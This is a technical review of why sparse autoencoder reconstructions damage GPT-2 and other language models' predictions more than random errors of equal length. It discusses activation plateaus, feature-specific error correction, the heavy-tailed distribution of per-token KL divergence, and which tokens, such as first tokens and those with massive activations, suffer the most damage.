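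The commenter proposed making a small change to the SAE's coefficients, without changing how many are active, and comparing its effect with that of a random error of equal length added to the reconstruction. The commenter expected the coefficient change to do more damage, but acknowledged that this explanation fits best when the SAE has a perfect dictionary and an imperfect encoder. It is less clear what to expect when both are imperfect, as they are in practice.

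The covariance objection and the error-correction account both hold that an error's harm depends on which directions it lies in, but the error-correction account adds that it also depends on how many features the error is spread over. The results with mixtures give this second idea only limited support. A real mixture, a₁ − a₂, should involve the features active in two particular texts, perhaps a few hundred of them, whereas there is no reason to expect a cov-random mixture to favour whole features over arbitrary combinations. Yet the two had almost the same average effect at layer 6. Single SAE dictionary directions, the most concentrated perturbations that Lee and Heimersheim tried, always had a larger effect than isotropic noise, but whether they had a larger effect than the cov-random mixture depended on the kind of SAE and its L0.

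Olmo and colleagues measured how steeply GPT-2's loss changes for very small steps in different directions. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed significantly faster along differences between real activations than along covariance-adjusted random directions. This is in tension with Lee and Heimersheim's result but doesn't contradict it outright, because they measured the divergence after a step of a given length, not the slope at the original activation. Together, the two results suggest that covariance captures much of what makes a direction sensitive, but not all of it.

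### Activation plateaus

The most visible sign of something like error correction is the activation plateau, a region around a real activation where perturbations barely affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations towards random ones while holding their length constant. When they started from a real activation, the KL barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but when they started from a random activation, it rose immediately. Shinkle and Heimersheim, in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025), describe the same pattern when interpolating between two inputs, with the output changing little for most of the way and then abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) calls these plateaus "stable regions".

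KL exaggerates the flatness because it grows with the square of small shifts in the prediction. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, therefore measured the distance between perturbed and unperturbed activations after the last layer. In 1,000 trials from an early layer of GPT-2 small, where a typical activation has a length of about 56, this distance changed most steeply at an average perturbation length of 20.6 when they moved towards a real activation and 26.2 when they moved towards a random one. These are difference directions, so Lee and Heimersheim's criticism applies to this gap too. The team also built artificial activations by adding up SAE dictionary directions in realistic proportions. The plateaus around these were less pronounced than those around real activations, so sums of dictionary directions, at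 least as the team chose them, lack something that makes real activations robust.

Plateaus could help explain why splicing in an SAE's reconstruction barely changes the prediction at most positions but changes it a lot at some. The prediction hardly changes if the SAE's error stays inside the plateau, but an error that is slightly larger or in a different direction could leave it. This is inferred from perturbation experiments, and none of these studies checked whether the positions with the highest SAE divergence are the ones where the reconstruction has left a plateau.

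Plateaus may not be evidence for superposition either. A commenter under Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that any model that behaves correctly should give similar outputs for similar inputs, and therefore for similar activations. If it also stores information along particular directions, random perturbations will disturb it less than perturbations along those directions. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain what makes the model so insensitive to perturbations. When he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between moving towards real activations and moving towards random ones disappeared. He took this to mean that the effect arises in the layers in between, not in the final conversion to probabilities.

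### Whether models treat features specially

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a more direct test. Feature-specific error correction is their name for the property that the error-correction story needs: a model should respond more strongly to changes along its features than to changes in other directions. They model the downstream response to a perturbation v as

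R(v) = F( Σ w_i · |f_i · v|^p )

where the f_i are unit vectors along candidate features, f_i · v is the extent of the perturbation along feature i, and w_i is the model's sensitivity to that feature. F is some function that turns the sum into a response, and it can include a plateau. The exponent p determines whether spreading a perturbation over several features weakens it.

For example, suppose an error has length 1 and the features are perpendicular and equally weighted. If the error lies along one feature, the sum is 1 for any p. If it is spread evenly over 100 features, its extent along each is 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. The sum is then 100 × 0.1^p, which is 1 when p = 2 but only 0.50 when p = 2.3.

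| Features sharing the error | Sum at p = 2 | Sum at p = 2.3 | Sum at p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

An error spread over 100 features would have to be about 35 per cent longer to restore the sum to 1 at p = 2.3. Because F is unknown, halving the sum may not halve the response. If there is a plateau, the halved sum could fall inside it and produce almost no response.

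When p = 2, which corresponds to the covariance objection, the model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others, but a single matrix describes all its sensitivities. That matrix has no more independent directions than the activation has dimensions, so it can't single out each of a much larger number of features. When p is above 2, a model can respond strongly along each of many features and weakly to mixtures of them, as error correction in superposition would require.

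To estimate p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B's residual stream at layer 2. They rotated the activation towards each direction, and towards mixtures of the two, until the change near the end of the model crossed a threshold. If the activation had to rotate farther towards an even mixture than towards either direction alone, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each, then p was above 2. Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions, the average differences between activations on matched texts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They also tried SAE dictionary directions and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for perturbations with a large downstream effect. As controls, they used random directions, principal components and averaged differences between unrelated activations.

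| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |

The contrastive result, an exponent p around 2.3, held in six models from different families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and also when the response was measured as KL. The control made from unrelated activations is the most informative here because its directions share the covariance of real activations. Its exponent is close to 2, so covariance alone doesn't explain the higher values for candidate features.

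The measured effect is small, however. With p = 2.3 and two equally sensitive features, a step split evenly between them has to be only about 5 per cent longer than a step along one of them to cross the threshold. The example that halves the sum over 100 features assumes that a rule fitted to pairs also holds for much larger mixtures. The true exponent could be higher, because the candidate directions may all be inexact. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

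The SAE result has a narrower basis than the contrastive one, since it comes from 33 highly active dictionary directions of one SAE, in one layer of one model. More importantly, the experiment perturbed activations along those directions and didn't test the errors SAEs make. An SAE's error at a given token might lie along two or three features or be spread over hundreds, and the error-correction explanation makes opposite predictions for the two cases. The exponent also doesn't measure the total damage, because the method divides out the model's sensitivity to each direction before comparing the directions with their mixture. The study therefore makes the rival explanation more credible but doesn't show that it accounts for any of Gurnee's gap.

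Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer other interpretations of their data. The plateaus might reflect a general learned robustness, or real activations might lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, with the model pushing small departures back onto it. In the second case, error correction wouldn't depend on fixed feature directions. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for directions with a high exponent p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p alone doesn't identify a feature.

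### Gurnee's reply

Gurnee thought the commenter's basic argument made sense but the full story was more complicated. He reasoned that if SAE errors lie along features and random errors don't, the SAE's KL at each token should always be in the upper tail of the values produced by random errors of the same length, and those random values should vary little. But when he measured individual tokens, some SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as an average random error, while others did far more.

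This counts against the simplest explanation, in which every SAE error is a small mistake along sensitive directions and does a similar amount of extra harm. It counts less against a version with thresholds, in which an error that changes a feature too little to cross the threshold would do almost nothing, while a slightly larger one could alter the prediction sharply. The damage would then vary widely from token to token. But this version can fit almost any mixture of harmless and harmful errors, so testing it requires predicting, before splicing, which errors will cross a threshold.

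## How unevenly the damage is spread over tokens

Published evidence shows that SAE reconstructions do far more damage at some tokens than at others. It doesn't establish that per-token KL is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, or how much of the total damage the worst tokens account for.

### What "heavy-tailed" means

Let K be the per-token KL at a randomly chosen position, and P(K > t) the share of positions where it exceeds t nats. If the tail is exponential, this share falls by the same factor with every extra nat. For example, if 1 per cent of tokens exceed 1 nat and 0.1 per cent exceed 2, then 0.01 per cent exceed 3. The distribution is heavy-tailed if P(K > t) exceeds C·e^(−λt) at some t, however large C is and however small the positive number λ. Equivalently, the average of e^(λK) is infinite for every positive λ.

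People often use "heavy-tailed" for weaker properties, such as skew. Per-token KL is almost certain to be skewed, because it can't go below zero and most of its values are close to zero. But the exponential distribution is skewed too, and it isn't heavy-tailed. A sample can also contain a few outliers without coming from a heavy-tailed distribution.

Calling the distribution a power law is a stronger claim than calling it heavy-tailed. It means that P(K > t) is proportional to t^(−α), so doubling t always divides the share of tokens above t by the same number. Every power law is heavy-tailed, but the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is heavy-tailed without being a power law. Gao and colleagues found a power law relating an SAE's average KL to its average squared error as the SAE grows, but it does not describe how the KL is distributed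 over tokens.

Per-token KL in a real model can't be heavy-tailed in the formal sense, because it has an upper bound. A model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities, are finite. If the spliced model's highest and lowest logits never differ by more than 30, then with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens no probability can fall below e^(−30)/50,000, and the KL can't exceed about 41 nats. The useful question is whether the share of tokens falls more slowly than an exponential would over the range that people actually observe, from perhaps a hundredth of a nat to ten nats.

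### Why the damage should be uneven

Suppose splicing changes the logit of each token v by δ_v, and p is the original distribution. The KL is then exactly

KL = ln( Σ p_v e^(δ_v) ) − Σ p_v δ_v

and for small changes this is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )δ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, and doubling every change quadruples the KL.

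In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) rewrites the same expression as a sum over pairs of tokens. Each pair contributes the squared change in the difference between its two logits, weighted by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Almost all the weight therefore falls on pairs of plausible tokens, and the total weight depends on the context. A pair's weight is 0.25 if each token has a probability of 0.5, but about 0.01 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

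The next table applies the exact formula to these two contexts. In each, the error lowers one token's logit by d and raises the other's by d. In the confident context, the error lowers the likely token's logit.

| Change in each logit, d | KL, even split (nats) | KL, 0.99 against 0.01 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 6.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

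A small error raises KL about twenty times less for the confident prediction than for the even split. A very large error raises it more, because the confident prediction has more probability to lose on its top token. Each row has four times the error of the row above, so the square law predicts a sixteenfold rise in KL. KL rises by less than that for the even split once the errors are large, and by more for the confident prediction.

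The square law therefore has a limited range. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested it by adding random noise to the weights of language models and found that it held while the average KL stayed below about 0.25 nats. The law also describes changes in the logits, and an SAE's error passes through the remaining layers before it reaches them. When Lee and Heimersheim increased the length of SAE error vectors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the average KL stayed nearly flat at first, consistent with the activation plateaus, and then rose roughly linearly.

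To a first approximation, the KL at a token is g·ε², where ε is the length of the SAE's error there and g is the model's sensitivity to an error in that direction in that context. A product of varying quantities can have a heavy tail even when none of them does. For example, the product of two independent, exponentially distributed quantities is heavy-tailed, because moderately large values of both are enough to make it very large. Squaring alone wouldn't produce a heavy tail if the errors followed a bell curve, since the tail of their squares falls off roughly exponentially.

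There is direct evidence that ε varies systematically between tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that Bloom's SAEs reconstruct single-token texts better when the token is common. Engels and colleagues could predict the length of an SAE's error from the activation. They could also predict the length of a large SAE's error at a given token from the length of a small SAE's error at the same token. So some activations are harder to reconstruct than others, and much of that ordering stays the same with a larger dictionary.

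### A log-normal illustration

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln KL = ln g + 2 ln ε. Sums of many independent influences tend towards a normal distribution, so it is natural to start by assuming that per-token KL is log-normal. This assumption is only a guess, but it shows how large the effects of such a spread can be.

Suppose the per-token KL is lognormal, with a median of 0.01 nats and a standard deviation of 2 in its logarithm. The mean is then e² ≈ 7.4 times the median, or 0.074 nats, and 84 per cent of tokens lie below it. One token in a hundred exceeds 1.05 nats, and one in a thousand exceeds 4.8. The worst 1 per cent of tokens account for 37 per cent of the total KL.

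| Distribution of per-token KL | Mean ÷ median | Share held by worst 1% | Share held by worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.4 | 6% | 0.8% |
| Log-normal, log standard deviation 1 | 1.6 | 9% | 2% |
| Log-normal, log standard deviation 1.5 | 3.1 | 20% | 6% |
| Log-normal, log standard deviation 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 14% |
| Log-normal, log standard deviation 2.5 | 23 | 57% | 28% |

All four log-normal distributions are formally heavy-tailed, but the first barely differs from the exponential in practice, so a distribution's spread matters more than whether it counts as heavy-tailed.

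For the log standard deviation of the KL to reach 2, tokens must vary widely in sensitivity. If one token in six had an error at least 35 per cent longer than the median, error length would contribute only 0.6 to this figure. Assuming that sensitivity and error length are independent, about one token in six would also have to be nearly seven times as sensitive as the typical token. This seems plausible, since the two contexts in the earlier table differ about twentyfold for small errors. The spread would be larger if the tokens with long errors were also the sensitive ones.

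Felicio's measurements on compressed models offer a rough check. They include J, the average of √KL over tokens divided by the square root of the average KL. J is 1 when every token has the same KL, and it falls as the divergence concentrates on fewer tokens. The median J was 0.75 on Wikipedia text and 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and the divergence comes from a few. If KL were log-normally distributed over tokens, J would equal e^(−σ²/8), where σ is the standard deviation of log KL. The two medians would then correspond to σ of about 1.5 and 2.8, and the worst 1 per cent of tokens would hold about 21 and 68 per cent of the total KL.

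That conversion assumes the log-normal shape, which Felicio didn't test, and quantising or pruning a model's weights is a different intervention from replacing one activation. Still, the conversion suggests that a spread of 2 is within the ordinary range for damaged language models, and that the kind of text can matter a great deal, so a tail measured on web pages may not carry over to mathematics.

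The log-normal guess must fail in the far tail. Among 2 million tokens drawn from the example distribution, the largest KL would typically be around 200 nats, well above any plausible ceiling. Above some KL, the real distribution must fall off faster than a log-normal, and if that starts at a low KL, the shares in the table would be smaller.

### Gurnee's histograms

The most direct evidence on SAEs comes from Gurnee, who plotted histograms of per-token KL at every layer of GPT-2 small, for the SAE reconstruction and for the ε-random substitution. The histograms cover the same 2 million tokens as his averages. To keep the plots legible, he set every value above 1.0 nat to 1.0, so a token at 1.2 nats and one at 8 nats share a bar. He also gave each distribution's 99.9th percentile, to give some idea of the values he clipped.

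The histograms describe ordinary tokens well but give little information about the worst ones. All values above 1 nat are grouped in the last bar, so the histograms can't show whether the tail in that range is long and exponential or heavy. The 99.9th percentile adds one point on the curve, but about 2,000 of the 2 million tokens lie above it, and their values could be barely higher or several times as high.

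The 99.9th percentile and the mean together set a minimum for the tail's share of the total divergence. In the log-normal example, the 99.9th percentile is 4.8 nats and the mean is 0.074, so the worst 0.1 per cent of tokens must account for at least 0.001 × 4.8 / 0.074, or 6.5 per cent, of the total. Their actual share is 14 per cent, so the bound can be too low by a factor of two even for a log-normal distribution.

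Gurnee made matching histograms for the increase in cross-entropy loss, but there he reported the mean in place of the 99.9th percentile.

### One reconstruction against 500 random errors

A long tail over all tokens could arise simply because some contexts are more sensitive to errors and some error vectors are longer. Gurnee ran a second test that holds context and error length constant. He replaced the layer 6 activation of the token at position 48 of a text with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the KL divergence. He then did the same with each of 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. He repeated this for several tokens, leaving the other positions in the text unchanged.

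Because the context and the error length are the same for all 501 substitutions, any difference in damage between them comes from the direction of the error. Gurnee used this test to reply to the error-correction explanation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random error, and many did far more. The direction of the SAE's error therefore adds to the unevenness caused by context and error length.

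He expressed each reconstruction's KL as a number of standard deviations from the random mean, which can make a modest difference look dramatic. A random error in 768 dimensions is spread over all directions, so its effect hardly varies from draw to draw. If the model responded equally to 200 of those dimensions and did not respond to the rest, the KL of random errors would have a standard deviation of about 9 per cent of its mean, and an SAE error with twice the mean KL would be almost 12 standard deviations above the mean. At a position where random errors cause 0.01 nats, that SAE error would cause only 0.02 nats. The test shows that errors in some directions do much more damage than random errors, but it covers too few tokens to show how often that happens or how much such tokens add to the average.

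### Other signs of a long tail

Logan Riggs recalled a similar pattern in a comment on Bloom's SAEs. In his earlier experiment on one layer of GPT-2 small, most datapoints had a similar loss with and without the SAE, but there was "a very long tail of datapoints that were worse off". He gave no numbers, and he was describing the increase in loss, which at any one position is a noisy estimate of the KL. Some of those datapoints may be in the tail because the next token was unlikely. Still, his description fits Gurnee's test.

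Xu found similarly uneven damage without SAEs. He changed the final hidden state of ten language models along the directions that the last step amplifies least, and compared the resulting loss with the loss from random changes of equal length, at one token in each of 1,024 documents. The tenth of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total excess. In an exponential distribution, the top tenth would account for about a third. This comparison is loose because the excess is negative in some documents, which lowers the total and makes the top tenth's share larger than it would be for a quantity like KL, which is never negative.

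Loss is uneven across tokens even in an undamaged model. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) argues that a heavy tail of high-loss tokens can dominate a language model's average loss. The damage from splicing is probably not spread much more evenly.

### A general shift and a long tail

Gurnee read his histograms as showing that the whole distribution had shifted "rather than a few outliers driving the mean increase". That seems to conflict with the view that a few catastrophic tokens cause the gap between SAE and random errors, so anyone who cites his post as evidence for that view is contradicting him.

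But a general shift is compatible with a long tail. Suppose random errors produce the log-normal distribution above, with a median of 0.01 nats, and the SAE's errors do exactly three times as much damage at every token. The median rises to 0.03 nats and the mean from 0.074 to 0.22. On a logarithmic scale, the whole distribution moves to the right without changing shape, as Gurnee described. The worst 1 per cent of tokens still account for 37 per cent of the increase in the mean, because they already accounted for 37 per cent of the total under random errors.

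Gurnee's reading does count against a different picture, in which the SAE is no worse than random noise at 99 per cent of tokens and far worse at the rest. In the same example, tripling the mean this way would require an average of almost 15 extra nats at each of the worst 1 per cent of tokens, while the median stayed the same. Even a histogram clipped at 1 nat would show that most of the distribution hadn't moved.

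The truth could also lie between these two pictures, with the SAE somewhat worse than random noise at almost every token and much worse at a minority. The 500-sample test gives some reason to expect this. If so, the tail would hold a larger share of the total KL under the SAE than under random errors. Gurnee's ratios of mean KL, from 2.2 to 4.5, are compatible with any of these mixtures, and he didn't publish the tail's share for either substitution.

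### Plots that would settle the shape

The missing plot is the survival curve, which gives P(K > t) for every t. With a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear horizontal one, an exponential tail is a straight line and a heavier tail curves upwards. With both axes logarithmic, a power law is a straight line. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) notes that if the curve bends upwards on the first plot and downwards on the second, the tail is fatter than an exponential but thinner than a power law. For per-token KL, that would fit a log-normal shape. A downward bend at the extreme right may only reflect the ceiling on KL, which forces one there whatever the shape is elsewhere.

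The curve should be fitted to the individual token values, not to binned ones. According to *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012), many distributions, including some without heavy tails, can look like a power law after binning. Even with the raw values, it may be impossible to choose between heavy-tailed shapes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) compared the candidates on 24 data sets and found it "extremely difficult" to tell log-normal from power-law behaviour. The choice matters little here, because an SAE researcher mostly needs to know whether the tail is heavier than exponential over the observed range, and by how much.

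Plotting the SAE's curve and the ε-random curve on the same logarithmic axes would also show whether the SAE produces extra outliers. If the SAE multiplied the damage by the same factor throughout, its curve would be the random one shifted sideways, whereas extra catastrophically damaged tokens would make the horizontal gap between the curves widen towards the right. Adding Lee and Heimersheim's covariance-matched perturbation would show whether realistic random errors have the same tail as the SAE or only the same mean.

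The plot should be accompanied by the shares of total KL that come from the worst 1 per cent and the worst 0.1 per cent of tokens. In Gurnee's data these are 20,000 and 2,000 tokens, enough for fairly stable estimates. Neighbouring tokens share their context and, under full splicing, each other's errors, so the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole sequences instead of single tokens.

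More recent papers tend to publish averages. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, defines its KL as the mean over positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives average loss increases for nine models, from about 18,000 predictions per model. The worst 0.1 per cent of those is only 18 tokens, too few to describe a tail reliably. Collecting more per-token values takes little extra work, since they are already computed to get the mean. Two million of them, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 8 megabytes per layer.

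## Which tokens suffer the largest divergence

The best-documented damage from splicing occurs at the first token of a text and, in chat models, at the markers between turns. Rare words don't appear to be damaged most, and a token's context and position seem to matter more than its rarity. In GPT-2 small, Gurnee found almost no correlation between how common a token is and how much more damage the SAE did there than random noise. But few studies have measured KL separately for different kinds of token. Much of the evidence concerns the norm of the reconstruction error or the loss, and neither necessarily tracks KL.

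### Two meanings of "rare"

The claim that the damage falls on rare tokens may refer to low-frequency tokens or to rare positions. A low-frequency token is a vocabulary item that seldom occurs in text, such as a piece of an unusual surname. A rare position is one of the few places in a text where the per-token KL is very high, even if the token there is as common as "the". The damage is greatest at rare positions by definition, so only the claim about low-frequency tokens needs testing.

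That claim is about the token the model has just read, because the per-token KL doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

### Word frequency in GPT-2 small

Gurnee measured the KL gap, which is the KL under the SAE reconstruction minus the KL under the ε-random substitution at the same position. For layer 6, he averaged the gap over all occurrences of each vocabulary item that appeared at least five times, then listed the 20 items with the highest averages. He saw no obvious pattern in the list, but the tokens looked rare. A commenter suggested that the model might have learned little about such tokens, which could lead to larger errors.

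Gurnee suspected the same when he first looked at the table, but later came to think it was mostly an illusion. An average over a handful of occurrences is very noisy, so low-frequency tokens should fill both ends of the ranking.

The log-normal example used earlier for per-token KL shows how strong this effect can be. There, one position in a thousand exceeds 4.8 nats and the mean is 0.074 nats. Suppose every vocabulary item has this same distribution, and 5,000 items occur exactly five times each. Of their 25,000 occurrences, about 25 will exceed 4.8 nats, and each of these raises its item's average to at least 0.96 nats. An item that occurs 5,000 times will almost always average within a few hundredths of a nat of 0.074. A list of the 20 highest averages would then consist entirely of low-frequency items, even though frequency has no effect on divergence in this example.

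In line with this account, Gurnee found approximately zero correlation between token frequency and the KL gap. He tested the gap rather than the KL itself, but that probably makes little difference. If the SAE's KL is about three times that of random noise on every token, the gap is about two thirds of the SAE's KL, so the two rise and fall together.

This is good evidence against a strong effect of frequency on the average gap, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Token frequencies are so uneven that a few very common tokens dominate any correlation with raw frequency. Suppose 20,000 tokens follow Zipf's law, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Even if the gap fell by a fixed amount with every doubling of frequency, its correlation with raw frequency would only be about −0.25, and noise in the averages would pull it closer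 to zero. Using the logarithm of frequency would make the test much more sensitive.

A correlation with the average is also weak evidence about extreme values. Low-frequency tokens could have the same average gap as common ones but a wider spread, and so account for a disproportionate share of the worst positions. Pooling tokens by frequency would test this. The thousands of vocabulary items that occur between five and ten times together cover tens of thousands of positions, enough to estimate the median and 99th percentile of KL and compare them with those of common tokens.

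Gurnee also noticed that the gap varied a lot between occurrences of the same token in his list, and concluded that the failures depend more on context than on the token. He may well be right, but the list is weak evidence, because a token can get onto it through one or two occurrences with very large gaps, and any such token will show a wide spread. A better test would be to split the text in half and rank the tokens separately in each half, since tokens that are reconstructed poorly regardless of context should rank near the top in both.

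### Common phrases and rare concepts

There is better evidence that low-frequency tokens are harder to reconstruct, at least when they stand alone. *Tokenized SAEs* tested single tokens on the SAEs that Gurnee used and found this trend at layers 5, 8 and 11. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens.

The proposed explanation is that the training data is imbalanced. Training an SAE minimises its average squared error, so the most frequent activations have the most influence on what it learns. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, some short sequences of words occur millions of times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. *Tokenized SAEs* estimates that between 35 and 45 per cent of the dictionary directions in these SAEs reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs, which leaves less of the dictionary for everything else.

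As a remedy, it proposes giving each vocabulary item a learned vector, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction whenever that token appears. The dictionary then doesn't need to use directions for individual tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, this cut the relative increase in loss after splicing from 7.6 to 4.5 per cent at layer 12, and from 15.5 to 12.1 per cent at layer 20, although the SAEs were trained only briefly. These are averages over all tokens, so they don't show whether low-frequency tokens gained the most.

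The paper suggests that the imbalance might also explain the excess damage Gurnee found. It doesn't test this, since it measures reconstruction error and loss rather than KL, and Gurnee's correlation gives the explanation little support. The two results come from the same family of SAEs, so the difference must come from what each study measured. In running text, an activation carries information about the context as well as the word, so difficulty with the word may be a small part of the total error. And a larger error does more damage only if the prediction is sensitive to it. After the first tokens of an unusual name, for instance, a model may be nearly certain of the next one, so small errors would hardly change its prediction.

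Concept frequency could still affect divergence, even if word frequency does not. A legal term of art may consist entirely of everyday words, and a common surname may refer to an obscure person. If the SAE has seen too few examples to learn a direction for the concept, its reconstruction will leave the concept out, and the KL will be high wherever the prediction depends on it. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic that is consistent with the first part of this explanation. It found that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurred predicted whether an SAE had learned a feature for it. Because SAEs can miss rare concepts, some researchers train specialised SAEs on a single subject, sometimes with extra weight on the worst-reconstructed examples.

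Gurnee's correlation couldn't have detected this, because it used token frequency, not concept frequency. But nobody seems to have shown that the positions with the highest KL are the ones where a rare concept matters. Testing this would require labelling a sample of those positions by topic and comparing them with ordinary positions that have the same token.

### The same positions at other layers and in larger SAEs

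Gurnee also found that the KL gap varied with the token's position in the sequence and with the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction. The second relationship is unsurprising, since larger errors do more damage. He found a small correlation with the number of active dictionary directions too, which he attributed to that number's correlation with cosine similarity.

Gurnee found the strongest correlations between the KL gap at one layer and the gap at other layers. At positions where the layer 6 SAE does badly, the SAEs at other layers tend to do badly too. He took this as a sign that some tokens are consistently harder for SAEs to represent faithfully.

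Another explanation is that the model's prediction is more sensitive to errors at some positions. Small errors change an evenly split prediction much more than they change a nearly certain one, and the original prediction is the same whichever layer the SAE replaces. The gap at an evenly split position would therefore tend to be large at every layer, even if the SAEs' errors at different layers were unrelated. Dividing the SAE's KL by the random error's KL at each position, instead of subtracting, would remove most of this shared sensitivity. If the ratios still correlated across layers, that would support Gurnee's reading.

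Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error at a token from a small SAE's error, which is independent evidence that some positions are harder to reconstruct than others. They multiplied the small SAE's squared error by a constant, using SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that all had about 60 active directions per token. The predictions were less accurate when the two SAEs differed more in size, but they remained good throughout.

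In Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the length of the reconstruction error much better than the token's identity did, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better. The number of active directions, the length of the activation and the model's loss at the token were also much poorer predictors than the full activation. Since an activation reflects both the token and what came before it, most of what makes a token hard to reconstruct beyond the early layers probably comes from its context. This agrees with Gurnee's reading of his table, and it doesn't depend on a short list of extreme cases.

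But these results concern the length of the error, which is only a rough guide to the KL divergence. Engels and colleagues didn't measure whether the tokens with the longest errors also had the largest changes in their predictions.

If KL does grow with the squared error, their result implies that larger dictionaries may not remove the worst cases. Suppose a larger SAE multiplies the squared error by 0.7 at every token. The KL then falls by about 30 per cent everywhere, so the worst 1 per cent of tokens keep the same share of the total.

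Tokens whose error is mainly nonlinear may gain even less from a larger SAE. Engels and colleagues tracked the linearly predictable and nonlinear parts of the error at each of 100 tokens. The linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant.

### The first token

Position matters most clearly at the start of a text. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's activations become harder to reconstruct later in the context, and suggest that later activations contain more features. The first token is by far the easiest to reconstruct by the usual measure, squared error divided by a baseline. But at most layers, splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss and the KL significantly more at the first token than elsewhere.

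At those layers, the first token's activation has a norm more than ten times that of the others. Earlier research had linked these large norms to attention. A head has to distribute its attention over the available tokens even when none of them is relevant, and it can place that attention on the first token. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that the component that causes the large norm is important for later tokens, but not for the prediction at the first token. They add that the model may subtract this component at the last layer.

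If so, an error can be large compared with everything else in the activation even when the relative score is good. Suppose the first token's activation is 20 times as long as an ordinary one.

| Position | Length of activation | Squared error as a share of squared length | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10% | 0.32 |
| First | 20 | 0.1% | 0.63 |

The first token's relative error is a hundred times smaller than that of other tokens, but its error vector is twice as long. While the activation's dominant component is present, the normalisation before each layer shrinks the error along with the rest of the activation. Once the model subtracts that component, the error is comparable in length to the remaining activation.

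The pattern fits this explanation because the exceptions are the earliest layers and the last one, where the first token's activation has a more normal length. In those layers, the loss at the first token is more in line with its reconstruction error. This is one of the few results on particular kinds of token to include a direct measurement of KL after splicing in an SAE, but it comes from one small model and a different family of SAEs from Gurnee's.

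First tokens are also numerous enough to distort measurements of the tail. In sequences of 128 tokens, as in Gurnee's experiment, they make up 0.8 per cent of all positions, eight times the share that lies above the 99.9th percentile. If every sequence opens with the same beginning-of-text marker, the activation and the KL at that position are always the same. If that KL is high, it would appear about 16,000 times in a sample of 2 million tokens and could set the 99.9th percentile on its own. Tail statistics should therefore also be reported without the first position.

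The first token can't fully explain Gurnee's results, though. In his single-position tests, he replaced only the activation at token 32 or token 48, leaving the first token intact. The SAE still did much more damage than random errors at token 32 on average, and at many of the individual tokens he tried at position 48.

When researchers splice at every position, a poor reconstruction of the first token could also harm predictions at later tokens. Later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token, so if its replacement no longer attracts that attention, they may take in information from other positions that they would otherwise ignore. Comparing full splicing with splicing everywhere except the first position would show how much of the damage at later tokens comes from the first token's reconstruction.

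### Tokens with very long activations

In some newer models, tokens after the first also have activations with very large norms. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studied such outliers in the middle layers of ten models, where between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position cut that direction's share from 97 per cent to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7 per cent, so excluding first tokens from a measurement does not always remove the outliers.

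These outliers make the usual reconstruction score almost useless for judging the rest of the activation. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An error that is negligible relative to an outlier can be large relative to an ordinary token's activation. The paper measures reconstruction and the average increase in loss, but not whether KL is higher at outlier tokens or ordinary ones.

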